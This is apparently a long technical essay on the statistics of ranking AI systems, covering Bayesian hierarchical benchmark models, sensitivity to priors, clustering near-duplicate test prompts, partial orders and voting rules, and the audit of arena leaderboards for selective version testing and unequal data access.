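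Luettgau and colleagues also present the conventional standard errors as overconfident because they are narrower than the model's intervals, but this comparison is misleading. A range of one standard error either way should cover the true value only about 68% of the time. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding score runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as the model's. With thousands of answers, both approaches also rank GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

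The claim about small samples depends heavily on the priors. In the first example, the prior for the spread between domains makes a value above 0.2 logits unlikely, but coding and reasoning were 1.8 logits apart. Thousands of answers were enough to overcome that prior. If there had been only 20 coding answers and the estimated spread had stayed at 0.1 logits, the coding estimate would have given those answers about 5% of the weight and the group average 95%. The fit would probably have increased the spread somewhat, but the estimate would have been stable mainly because the data had little influence on it.

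The package is more clearly useful for agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four systems on the 165 tasks of GAIA, usually ten times per setting, for 11,650 attempts in all. On most tasks a system either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model, which treats attempts as independent once it has allowed for the overall difficulty of the task, doesn't fit this pattern well. They therefore gave each task its own success rate:

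number of successes ~ Binomial(n, r)

r ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

The Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Its parameter p is the expected success rate, and a small φ means most tasks have success rates near 0% or 100%. If φ is 0.5, ten attempts at one task give only as much information about the average success rate as 1.4 attempts at different tasks, so treating them as ten independent results would make the error bars far too narrow.

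This Beta-Binomial model did better on a measure of how well a model is expected to predict new data. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found a similar improvement on the competition problems of AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a test of agents. In the GAIA runs, more reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at every level of difficulty, but it improved o1's results only on easy and medium tasks.

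*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. The hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This is encouraging, but a strong prior would also reduce sensitivity, even if it didn't improve accuracy. The hierarchical estimates were also less biased on question-and-answer benchmarks, which is better evidence for the method.

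I would not adopt the package's rule for deciding whether two systems perform equally well.

Under one rule, two systems are equivalent if the narrower of their credible intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one system's ability has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a barely tested system's has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first interval lies inside the second, yet the barely tested system has an 84% probability of being stronger, and the probability that the two are within 0.2 of each other is only 19%. The probability that two abilities differ by less than a margin that matters in practice, calculated from the posterior draws, is a better test of equivalence.

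### Questions that resemble each other

Benchmark questions are often similar to one another, especially in security tests, where people write many versions of an attack that works. A system that fails one version will probably fail the others, so 60 such questions may provide much less information than 60 independent ones.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, built a model that finds these groups automatically. Like Helm and colleagues' method, it represents each question's meaning as a list of numbers. It then divides the questions into S clusters. S is unknown. Its prior is broad, with an average of about half the number of questions. All questions in a cluster k share one success rate, and the overall rate is the plain average across clusters:

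p_k ~ Beta(1, 1)

overall rate = (p_1 + … + p_S) / S

Beta(1, 1) gives every rate from 0% to 100% the same prior probability. A cluster of 20 near-copies counts as much as a single unusual question.

The new statistical model was tested on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that looks for security weaknesses, using two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Treating every question as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The new statistical model reduced the average error in predicting results on held-out questions by 4% to 73%.

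It also changed how the two systems compared. One set of attacks tries to make a system produce control codes that could disrupt other software. The table shows how often those attacks succeeded, so lower is better:

| Method | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions independent | 31% | 21% |
| Clusters by meaning | 26% | 24% |
| Clusters by shared words | 25% | 24% |
| Clusters labelled by people | 20% | 23% |

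Pythia looks clearly safer in the first row, about equal in the next two and slightly worse in the last. Which questions count as the same can therefore matter more than how many there are.

The corrected intervals need careful interpretation. For Mamba on these attacks, the interval narrowed from 22%–40% to 24%–28%, even though the estimated number of independent questions was lower. It narrowed because the hierarchical model averages over the clusters in this particular benchmark, each tested many times, and doesn't allow for other kinds of attack that the benchmark might have included. The results were similar under different broad priors but changed under strongly informative ones.

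### Epoch's Bayesian index

Epoch AI announced the Bayesian version of its index on 4 November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry and Álvarez, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The Bayesian model provides better-justified uncertainty estimates, and it allows direct comparisons between systems, which the old index's separate intervals didn't.

Barry had already published a Bayesian version by August. It treated each observed score as scattered around its expected value with a Beta distribution, which, unlike a bell curve, can't produce scores below 0% or above 100%. If μ is the expected score on benchmark b, this kind of likelihood can be written

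score ~ Beta(μφ_b, (1 − μ)φ_b)

where a smaller φ_b means noisier scores. The scatter is naturally smaller near 0% and 100%, whereas the earlier least-squares fit treated a miss of 5 points the same everywhere.

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reported that the new index's results depend on what value replaces a perfect score. A Beta likelihood would explain this, because it generally can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so the analyst has to enter a slightly lower one. The logit is 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. With φ_b = 20, replacing a perfect score with 99.9% instead of 99% raises the best-fitting expected score from about 97% to nearly 99%, an increase of 0.8 logits, even though the system hasn't changed. The effect is largest for systems with several perfect scores and few other scores.

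Published standings don't separate the effect of the new method from that of new systems. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied behind them at 166. A week after the method changed, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same newsletter that the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Measuring the new method's effect would require comparing both versions on the same scores.

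### Four abilities from six scores

In September 2026, another group of researchers extended Barry's earlier version to four abilities per system and included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. This was a harder test because no single ability could describe both people and AI systems. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern.

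In their model, the expected score is

c_b + (1 − c_b) · σ(a_b1·θ_m1 + a_b2·θ_m2 + a_b3·θ_m3 + a_b4·θ_m4 − d_b)

Here c_b is the score from guessing, the four θ's are the abilities of system m, the a's are how much benchmark b depends on each ability, and d_b sets the benchmark's difficulty. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers named each ability based on the benchmarks that depended on it most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests).

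Only 6% of the grid had scores, and the average system or group of people had about six. Many combinations of abilities and weights explained these scores equally well, so repeated runs of the software reached two different sets of axes. The researchers then added two assumptions:

- People with more expertise are at least as good on every ability. For example, a committee of experts can't be worse than one of its members.
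- Each new release in a family, such as the Claude Opus line, is probably better than the last, by more if the gap between them is longer. The scores can override this.

With the first assumption alone, the runs still produced two sets of axes. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes, but four converged to a second solution. That solution placed the groups of people an average of 2.7 units lower in agentic capabilities and moved 18 older or smaller systems. Both solutions fit the scores equally well.

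The two solutions lead to different conclusions. In the majority solution, the best systems had probably passed average people in fluid intelligence and would overtake committees of experts in agentic capabilities by mid-2027. In the minority solution, they were still below average people in fluid intelligence but would very soon overtake every group in agentic capabilities. The main forecasts use only the six majority runs, so their intervals don't reflect this disagreement. The majority solution also doesn't have a 60% probability just because six of the ten runs reached it, since the number of runs that get stuck in each solution depends partly on where they started.

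There is some evidence for the added assumptions, since the final model predicted left-out scores better than the version without them and much better than a single-ability model. But the second assumption makes it harder to use the results as evidence of progress, because it gives newer systems a higher expected ability before their scores are taken into account. Ho and colleagues' fit used no release dates, so its upward trend came from the scores alone. In the four-ability model, recent systems had no scores on the older tests that define the fourth axis, so their positions on it came from the prior. The model's forecasts omit that axis.

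They also checked where each actual score fell within its predicted range. If the ranges had been the right width, the scores would have been spread evenly across the predicted probabilities. Too many fell near the middle, so the ranges were wider than the data required. The intervals for abilities may still be too narrow, since two solutions can predict the same scores from quite different abilities.

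### When the prior is in charge

The four-ability index illustrates the main objection to Bayesian ranking, which is that the prior determines the result when data are sparse. Some statisticians prefer frequentist methods, which they judge by coverage in repeated samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses frequentist methods for small evaluations, but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

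Luettgau and colleagues reply that readers can criticize a prior because analysts state it, and that a supposedly neutral prior is often unreasonable. A very broad prior on the logit scale, such as Normal(0, 10), implies a 77% chance that a system scores below 5% or above 95%. Normal(0, 1) is more sensible for many benchmarks, since it puts 95% of the probability between 12% and 88%. They recommend checking what scores a prior implies before fitting the model.

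Analysts can also measure the prior's influence. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, did so for a simple model that predicts a system's success rate on a benchmark. If m is the prior's average, and the system has succeeded on s of n questions, the prediction is

(2m + s) / (2 + n)

The prior counts as much as two answers, so after n answers its share of the weight is 2/(2 + n), which is 6% when n = 31. Changing m from 0.1 to 0.9 then moves the prediction by less than 5 percentage points.

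One experiment compared different priors on the same answers for 79 pairs of a system and a benchmark. After 31 answers, the mean squared error was between 0.174 and 0.175 for every prior mean tested. A prior worth 32 observations did worse, with an error of 0.192. Averaged over all stages, from no answers to 31, a prior mean of 50% did slightly better than one estimated from millions of public results. The prior mattered much more at the early stages, and in an empty cell the estimate depends entirely on it.

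The same check works for the four-system grid. Suppose that the prior for how much harder Test 2 is than Test 1 has a standard deviation of 1, that the priors for abilities are very broad, and that each test has 100 questions. The probability that C is stronger than A is then:

| Prior average for the extra difficulty of Test 2 | Without a bridge | With B as a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% |
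| 1 | 67% | 75% |

Without the bridge, changing the prior reverses the order. Even with a million questions per test, the two priors would give probabilities of 29% and 68%. They nearly agree once the bridge is included. Showing both rows lets readers see which comparison rests on evidence, which is a good answer to the criticism that Bayesian methods hide their assumptions.

But agreement between priors doesn't mean the result is right. Ergun and colleagues note that their check doesn't protect against an unrepresentative sample or an inadequate model. In the bridged grid, if B's developer publishes only its best run on Test 2, 45%, the two probabilities fall to 52% and 59%. They still nearly agree, so the check doesn't reveal the problem. An analyst could add a term to the model that makes high scores more likely to be published, but the published scores alone contain little information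 about how large the term should be. Its size would have to come from another prior or from running the missing tests.

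## The case against a single ranking

Suppose system A scores 80% in coding and 60% in mathematics, and system B scores the reverse. If coding has weight w and mathematics has weight 1 − w, A's average is 60 + 20w and B's is 80 − 20w, so A leads when w is above one half. Adding more questions in either subject won't determine the order, because it depends on how much the reader cares about each subject. Critics of single rankings conclude that A and B should stay unordered until someone states the weights.

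On a sparse grid, the choice of tests implicitly sets the weights. If three of the four available benchmarks are about coding, a plain average gives coding a weight of 75%, and A leads by 75 to 65. Fitted scales also have implicit weights. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, benchmarks with steep curves count for more, and splitting a benchmark in two doubles its influence.

In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) measured how much the weights given to tests can affect a ranking, using the 22 entries on the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, an older collection of language tests. In their analysis, one system beats another if the tests on which it scores higher carry more total weight. Ten systems could beat or tie every rival under some set of weights. Some of those sets are extreme. T5, a Google system, wins, for example, if two reading tests have equal weight and the others have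 none. The other 12 systems can't come first under any weights, and readers can accept that result without agreeing on how much each test matters.

### Ranking only some of the pairs

A partial order ranks one system above another only if the first scores higher under every reasonable weighting. Suppose a third system, C, scores 75% in coding and 55% in mathematics. A beats C under any weights because it is better at both. B beats C only if coding's weight is below 62.5%. If everyone agrees that coding should count for between 40% and 60%, A and B both rank above C but remain unordered relative to each other.

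*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance (2022)* extends this idea from weights to utility functions, which assign a value to each combination of results. One system ranks above another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function that fits the analyst's assumptions. Stronger assumptions about the size of differences leave fewer pairs unordered.

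Requiring a win on every test quickly becomes too strict as tests are added. If two equally strong systems had independent results on ten tests, the chance that one of them would win all ten is 1 in 512. Real benchmarks are correlated, so one system wins every test more often than that, but mostly when the two systems differ greatly in strength.

Partial orders can be detailed when the data are complete. *Rank Confidence Sequences (2026)* compared 395 systems on one benchmark at a time and ranked a pair only when the answers so far gave strong enough evidence. Of the pairs with different final scores, the method had correctly ordered 86% halfway through MMLU and 26% halfway through WinoGrande. But every system answered the same questions in these tests. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards (2026)*, which gives each system a range of ranks across tasks, requires every system to have taken every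 task.

### Filling the gaps with the worst and best scores

A missing percentage score must lie between 0 and 100. We can therefore test whether one system certainly leads another by filling the first system's gaps with 0% and the second's with 100%. If the first is still ahead, no missing score could reverse the order. The economist Charles Manski developed such bounds for missing data, and *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) applies them to comparisons between two ranking algorithms. The bounds require no assumption about why data are missing, so they hold even if developers have hidden their worst results.

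Here are the bounds for the earlier four-system grid, including the bridge through B:

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | | 40% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| C | | 70% | 35% | 85% |
| D | | 50% | 25% | 75% |

None of the six pairs has a certain order. C beat D by 20 points on Test 2, but D could still rank above C if it did much better on Test 1.

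Assumptions can narrow the bounds. If Test 2 is at least as hard as Test 1 for every system, C would score at least 70% on Test 1, which puts it above B but doesn't determine the order of any other pair. If we instead assume that whichever system scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other, C ranks above D, and A, C and D all rank above B. The order of A relative to C and D remains unknown. This assumption rules out two systems having opposite strengths, which was the reason for avoiding a single ranking.

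Larger sparse grids do no better. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of benchmarks that two systems have taken, and s₁ and s₂ their average scores on those benchmarks. The first system certainly leads only if

f₁·s₁ > (1 − f₂) + f₂·s₂

If two systems have scores on fractions f₁ and f₂ of the benchmarks, their order can be certain only if f₁ + f₂ is greater than 1, even when the first system has perfect scores and the second has only zeros. In Ho and colleagues' grid, the average system had scores on about a fifth of the benchmarks, so the order of two such systems could never be certain.

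These bounds are too cautious for most purposes, since nobody expects a leading system to score 0% on an easy test, but they show how much of a published order comes from assumptions. Leaderboard publishers could also explain why they leave a pair of systems unordered. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare? (2026)* proposes labels that distinguish between missing data, too little precision, disagreement between graders, and dependence on what the ranking is supposed to measure.

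### Separate rankings

Many users only need to know which system is best at their own kind of work. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that rankings based on human votes change with the length and subject of the request. It recommends ranking systems only when the votes clearly support an order, rather than choosing one arbitrarily.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading (2026)* divided votes by language and task. The resulting rankings had more lopsided win probabilities than rankings from votes divided at random or by hour, so the differences don't come just from using smaller groups. The study then searched for the smallest set of rankings that represented 95% of the data well enough. One ranking was enough under a loose standard, but a stricter standard required five.

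Dividing the data by subject leaves less evidence for each ranking, and the subject versions of Epoch AI's index can already rest on only two benchmarks per system. Someone also has to decide what each subject includes. Within a coding ranking, systems that are good at different kinds of programming raise the same problem that A and B raise in an overall ranking.

### Benchmarks as voters

Combining benchmarks resembles an election in which each benchmark is a voter and the systems are candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that elections with three or more candidates face an unavoidable conflict. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, adapted the theorem to AI. No rule that uses only each benchmark's order can always produce a full ranking and also meet these conditions:

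- It works for every possible combination of orders.
- If every benchmark puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single benchmark decides every comparison.
- Whether A ranks above B depends only on how the benchmarks order those two.

Ranking by win rate, the share of comparisons with other systems that a system wins, breaks the last condition, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose that A beats B on three benchmarks and B beats A on two, and that a third system, C, then joins:

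| Number of benchmarks | Order before C joins | Order after C joins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A | B, C, A |

Before C is added, A wins 3 of its 5 comparisons with B and ranks first. After C is added, A has won 6 of its 10 comparisons and B has won 7 of its 10, so B ranks first. C ranks last, and the order of A and B has not changed on any benchmark.

Averages avoid this problem on a complete grid because adding C doesn't change the scores of A or B. They use the size of each score, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But they break the last condition in another way, because the overall order of two systems also depends on how far apart they score on each benchmark. With coding and mathematics weighted equally, the original A and B tie at 70. Suppose the mathematics test has four options per question, and someone replaces half of the correct answers in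 its answer key with random ones. A's expected mathematics score falls from 60% to 42.5%, and B's from 80% to 52.5%. B is still better at mathematics, but A now leads overall by 61 to 56. A benchmark with widely spread scores can dominate an average in the same way, which comes close to breaking the third condition.

Rofin and colleagues counted how often adding new systems to a leaderboard changed the order of two systems already on it. They started with a random pair, added the others one at a time, and repeated this 50 times. Ranking by average score never reversed the pair. On GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, the order changed about eight times per run under the Borda count, which awards points for each system's position and usually gives the same ranking as win rates. Ranking systems only by how many rivals each one beats on a majority of tasks reduced this to about three.

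Zhang and Hardt searched for the weaker systems that would most disrupt a leaderboard's ranking if added. On more than half of 11 leaderboards ranked by win rate, adding such systems could move a system in the top fifth by at least half the number of places in that group. This could be a small shift, since seven of the leaderboards had only 26 systems, where it could mean two places among the top five. They also added random answers to benchmarks that use averages. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, noise in at most half of each test's answers could move a system about 45 places among the top 100. Across benchmarks, the rankings changed most easily where the tests differed most in how they ordered the systems.

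### Majorities and shortlists

Comparing each pair by majority satisfies independence, but the results can form a cycle, as user votes sometimes do. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found an example in HELM's results for formal logic questions, using accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. They found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Averaging ranks removed the cycles, but the order of two systems could then depend on which others were included. On world history, adding Llama 2, the least accurate system, put GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus, which had been two places ahead of it.

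The count of 51 comes from searching for circles, which are much less common in a typical comparison. Across 83 selected groups of systems and many combinations of measures, majority voting gave a consistent order 94% of the time, against 67% for random orders. It was consistent every time with three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Circles can't arise with an odd number of measures if the systems can be arranged in a line, for example from small to large, so that the results on each measure are best at one point and get steadily worse on either side.

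When majorities form a circle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting the smallest group of systems whose members all beat every system outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public store of machine learning results. Forty gave a consistent full ranking, and another 21 had one clear winner. Of the remaining 19, all but one gave a shortlist that left out at least one system.

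A ranking rule that is weak in one respect may be strong in another. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to move a system into first place overall, assuming that training on a test guarantees first place on it. On a suite of 24 tests, the typical system needed training on 22 when systems were ranked by win rate and 13 when they were ranked by average score.

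### Voting when scores are missing

Voting rules can also produce a full ranking from an incomplete grid. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, consider every complete order that fits the known results on a test and treat them as equally likely. If A beats B and C has no score, C could come first, second or third, so C beats A in one third of the possible orders and beats B in two thirds. Each system's total is the sum of these fractions over all tests.

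On the four-system grid with its bridge, the totals are 4.25 for C, 3.83 for A, 3.00 for D and 0.92 for B. The worst-case bounds could not order any two of these systems. The method ranks all four because it assumes that an untested system is equally likely to finish in any position. If mostly strong systems took a test, that assumption overrates the weak systems that didn't take it.

Himmi and colleagues tested their method by removing scores at random and comparing each new ranking with the one from the full data. With 5% to 40% of scores missing, their rankings usually stayed closer to the full-data ranking than rankings based on average scores did. On GLUE, the two methods chose the same top system only 10% of the time. A more stable ranking can still be wrong, and removing scores at random doesn't reproduce what happens when developers withhold bad results.

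Independence is also less attractive when scores are missing. B's results change the estimated order of A and C on this grid because they show how much harder Test 2 is. A rule that ignored B to satisfy Arrow's condition would discard the only evidence linking A and C.

### A general factor and a Claude factor

Weights would matter little if every benchmark ranked systems in nearly the same order. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham checked how close the data come to this by applying principal component analysis to the scores behind Epoch's index. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variation between systems, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

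The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weights to all of its main benchmarks, so it seems to measure general capability. The second gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five systems that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

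Burnham called the second component "borderline significant" because it was barely larger than those in random data of the same shape. He also filled in each system's missing scores from its five nearest neighbours, which may have exaggerated patterns in the known scores. Still, the component matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents. The number of factors remains unsettled, since BenchPress worked best with two and the extended Bayesian index used four.

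Burnham gives two possible explanations for a strong general factor. One underlying ability might govern performance on very different tasks, or developers might be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. But in the second case, a system's coding results would do little to predict its performance in a subject its developer had neglected, so he takes the Claude factor as slight evidence for separate abilities.

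### Does one factor settle the order at the top?

One argument for a single scale is that benchmarks mostly rank systems in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs covering different subjects. It acknowledges that these figures depend on which systems are included. Almost any benchmark will put systems released years apart in the same order, but the order of systems released close together may vary from one benchmark to another.

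A general factor can explain most of the variation in scores and still be little help in ranking the leading systems. Suppose that it explains 80% of the variation, and the rest is independent from one system to the next. In a random pair, the system with more general ability would score higher on a given benchmark about 85% of the time. If the two systems' general abilities differed by only a tenth of a standard deviation, that figure would fall to 56%.

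The published index values also indicate that one factor can order generations of systems, but that the order of the leaders depends mainly on the task. In September 2026, 1.4 index points separated first place from fourth. Near the middle of the curve, that gap predicts a difference of about 7 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 3 on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues' predictions had a typical error of about 10 percentage points per system. If such errors are independent and normally distributed, the first system would beat the fourth about 70% of the time on ARC-AGI and 58% on WeirdML. First place led GPT-4 by 36 index points, which leaves almost no doubt that it would score higher.

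### What is a unit of capability?

Weights also require a common unit, because someone has to decide how much coding is equivalent to a given amount of mathematics. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such unit exists, because the distances between abilities come from the choice of curve. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would at best determine the order of abilities, not the distances between them.

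Lewis concedes that the broad picture would hold, since Epoch AI's index values correlate at about 0.97 with the systems' ranks. But he thinks changes in the benchmarks could explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Many new tests of reasoning appeared at the same time as reasoning systems, and their slopes averaged about 1.5 times those of older tests.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis argues that they don't measure capability in equal steps either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. That update added more minutes than all previous progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it was only about 1.3 doublings.

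The choice of units can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees to weight the subjects equally. Suppose one system scores 95% in coding and 60% in mathematics, and another scores 85% and 72%. The second leads by one percentage point on average, but the first leads by 0.34 if we average the logits of the scores instead. If the first system had been ahead in both subjects, it would have led in any units and under any weights.

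## How arena leaderboards have misused ratings

Ratings from an arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers, depend on which comparisons go into the calculation. Bradley-Terry assumes that each name refers to one fixed system, that nobody has selected results for being high, that old and new comparisons involve similar requests, and that voters choose the answer they prefer. If one of these assumptions fails, the fault is in the data rather than the method. Bradley-Terry also assumes that one number per system can predict the result of every pairing, and this assumption is part of the method, so it can fail even when the data are clean.

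### The wrong system under the right name

In early April 2025, Meta's new system, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on Chatbot Arena. This puzzled users, who didn't find it better than systems ranked below it. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely explanation is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

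LMArena confirmed this in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry had been customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the version Meta had actually released, and promised to update its rules.

The leaderboard gave one version's rating to a different system. Users did like the version they saw, and the formula worked correctly, so more votes would have made the rating more precise without correcting this error. Arena's policy of April 2026 lets a developer offer a system on the website shortly before its release, but only if the developer confirms in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena removes the system if it learns that they differ, though the policy doesn't specify how Arena would find out.

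### The audit of April 2025

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 243 systems from 42 developers. They combined about two million past battles with 14,300 leaderboard records and 197,000 requests that the website had sent to systems made by Cohere, an AI company. They also collected 5,800 battles from the live website between January and March 2025, because LMArena removes battles involving unreleased systems from the data it publishes. To find out who had made an anonymous system, they asked the system itself and accepted its answer if it was consistent. They acknowledge that this may have led to some mistakes.

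Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's systems seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found ten unreleased model versions from Google on Chatbot Arena and 27 from Meta, with all of Meta's tested in the month before Llama 4 came out. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for systems that interpret images. Reka, a small company, had one, and no university had any.

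### Publishing the best of several versions

A developer that privately tests ten versions of a model can release the one with the highest rating. In its first reply, LMArena said its policy prevents developers from reporting only their highest score, because LMArena publishes only the score of the version they release. Willison objected that this does not address the paper's argument. If a developer uses the private scores to decide which version to release, it will usually release the one with the highest score. Private testing lets developers withhold bad results, which random pairing was supposed to prevent.

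Choosing the highest score inflates the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each of ten versions has 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, so that each rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

expected inflation = 1.54 × 11 ≈ 17 points

That is nearly the gap between fourth and tenth place in Arena's sample top ten. With 27 versions, the multiplier is 2.0 and the inflation is 22 points.

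Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere system, to LMArena's leaderboard. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other systems between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. The difference is indeed only 1.1 standard errors, but the criticism stands because a developer who sees both scores can publish the higher one. Two different versions of a larger system, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

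When the versions differ in quality, choosing the highest score also tends to pick a better system. The table shows the expected gain from the best of ten versions, again with 1,000 votes each:

| Standard deviation of the versions' true strengths | Total gain | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 11 points | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 points | 49 | 43 | 6 |

This supports LMArena's argument that any large gain must come mostly from real differences between the versions. LMArena estimates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 calculated above. LMArena also says that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If the old votes still count, an inflation of 17 points falls to about 6 after 2,000 new ones. Discarding the old votes would remove it at once. Arena discarded earlier votes in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude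 Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month, but it didn't give a reason.

New votes don't remove the real improvement that comes from picking the best of several versions, though this is an improvement only in what Arena's voters like. A developer that tries ten versions can therefore outrank one that tries only one, even if the second developer's systems are better on average. LMArena thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best system. That is reasonable if the aim is to help developers, but it makes the leaderboard worse for comparing companies unless readers know how many versions each one tried.

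The audit's largest estimates come from a simulation and are inconsistent. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena correctly objected that the result depends on how much variation the simulation assumes. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting noise can produce.

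Similarity between versions offers less protection against this problem in an arena than on a fixed test. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a lead must be to rule out luck if a developer tried 27 versions on a fixed test. In its examples, the required lead was the same as for 5 to 19 independent versions, because related versions tend to get the same questions wrong. In an arena, different people judge each version on different requests, so even identical copies have largely independent errors.

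### Who receives the battles

Between January and March 2025, a single system from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles. The highest daily share for a single system was 22% at xAI, 18% at Meta and 3% at Reka. LMArena replied that it shows the best systems more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience.

Extra battles don't by themselves raise a system's rating. Ten times as many votes cut its standard error by about two thirds, so systems shown more often have more precise ratings. How battles are divided among systems can change the ratings themselves only if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong about some pairs. Still, Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the website was using its designers' 2024 rule for choosing the most informative pairs.

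The unequal shares matter more for access to data. A developer that runs its own system receives every request LMArena sends to that system, while one whose system runs on another company's servers may have to ask LMArena for the data and can get only 20% of it. Running more versions also brings in more requests. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

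LMArena disputed the audit's estimate of how much data goes to open systems, but the disagreement is mostly about what "open" means. Singh and colleagues attribute 61.4% of the data to closed systems, 29.7% to systems that anyone can download, and 8.9% to fully open-source systems. LMArena objected to an earlier version of the last figure and put open systems at 40.9%, but its figure includes downloadable systems. The audit's total for both groups is similar, at 38.6%.

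### Training on arena data

Singh and colleagues tested whether arena data would help a developer. They trained three copies of a small Cohere system in the same way, except that arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the website, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
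|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the extra training improved the system's performance in the arena but not in general.

LMArena correctly replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard. The change in win rate would equal about 200 points on the rating scale, but nobody has shown that human voters would respond as GPT-4o did. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing what Arena's visitors ask, because it included no comparison with the same amount of ordinary chat data from elsewhere. MMLU scores can't settle this either, because multiple-choice questions don't measure conversational quality.

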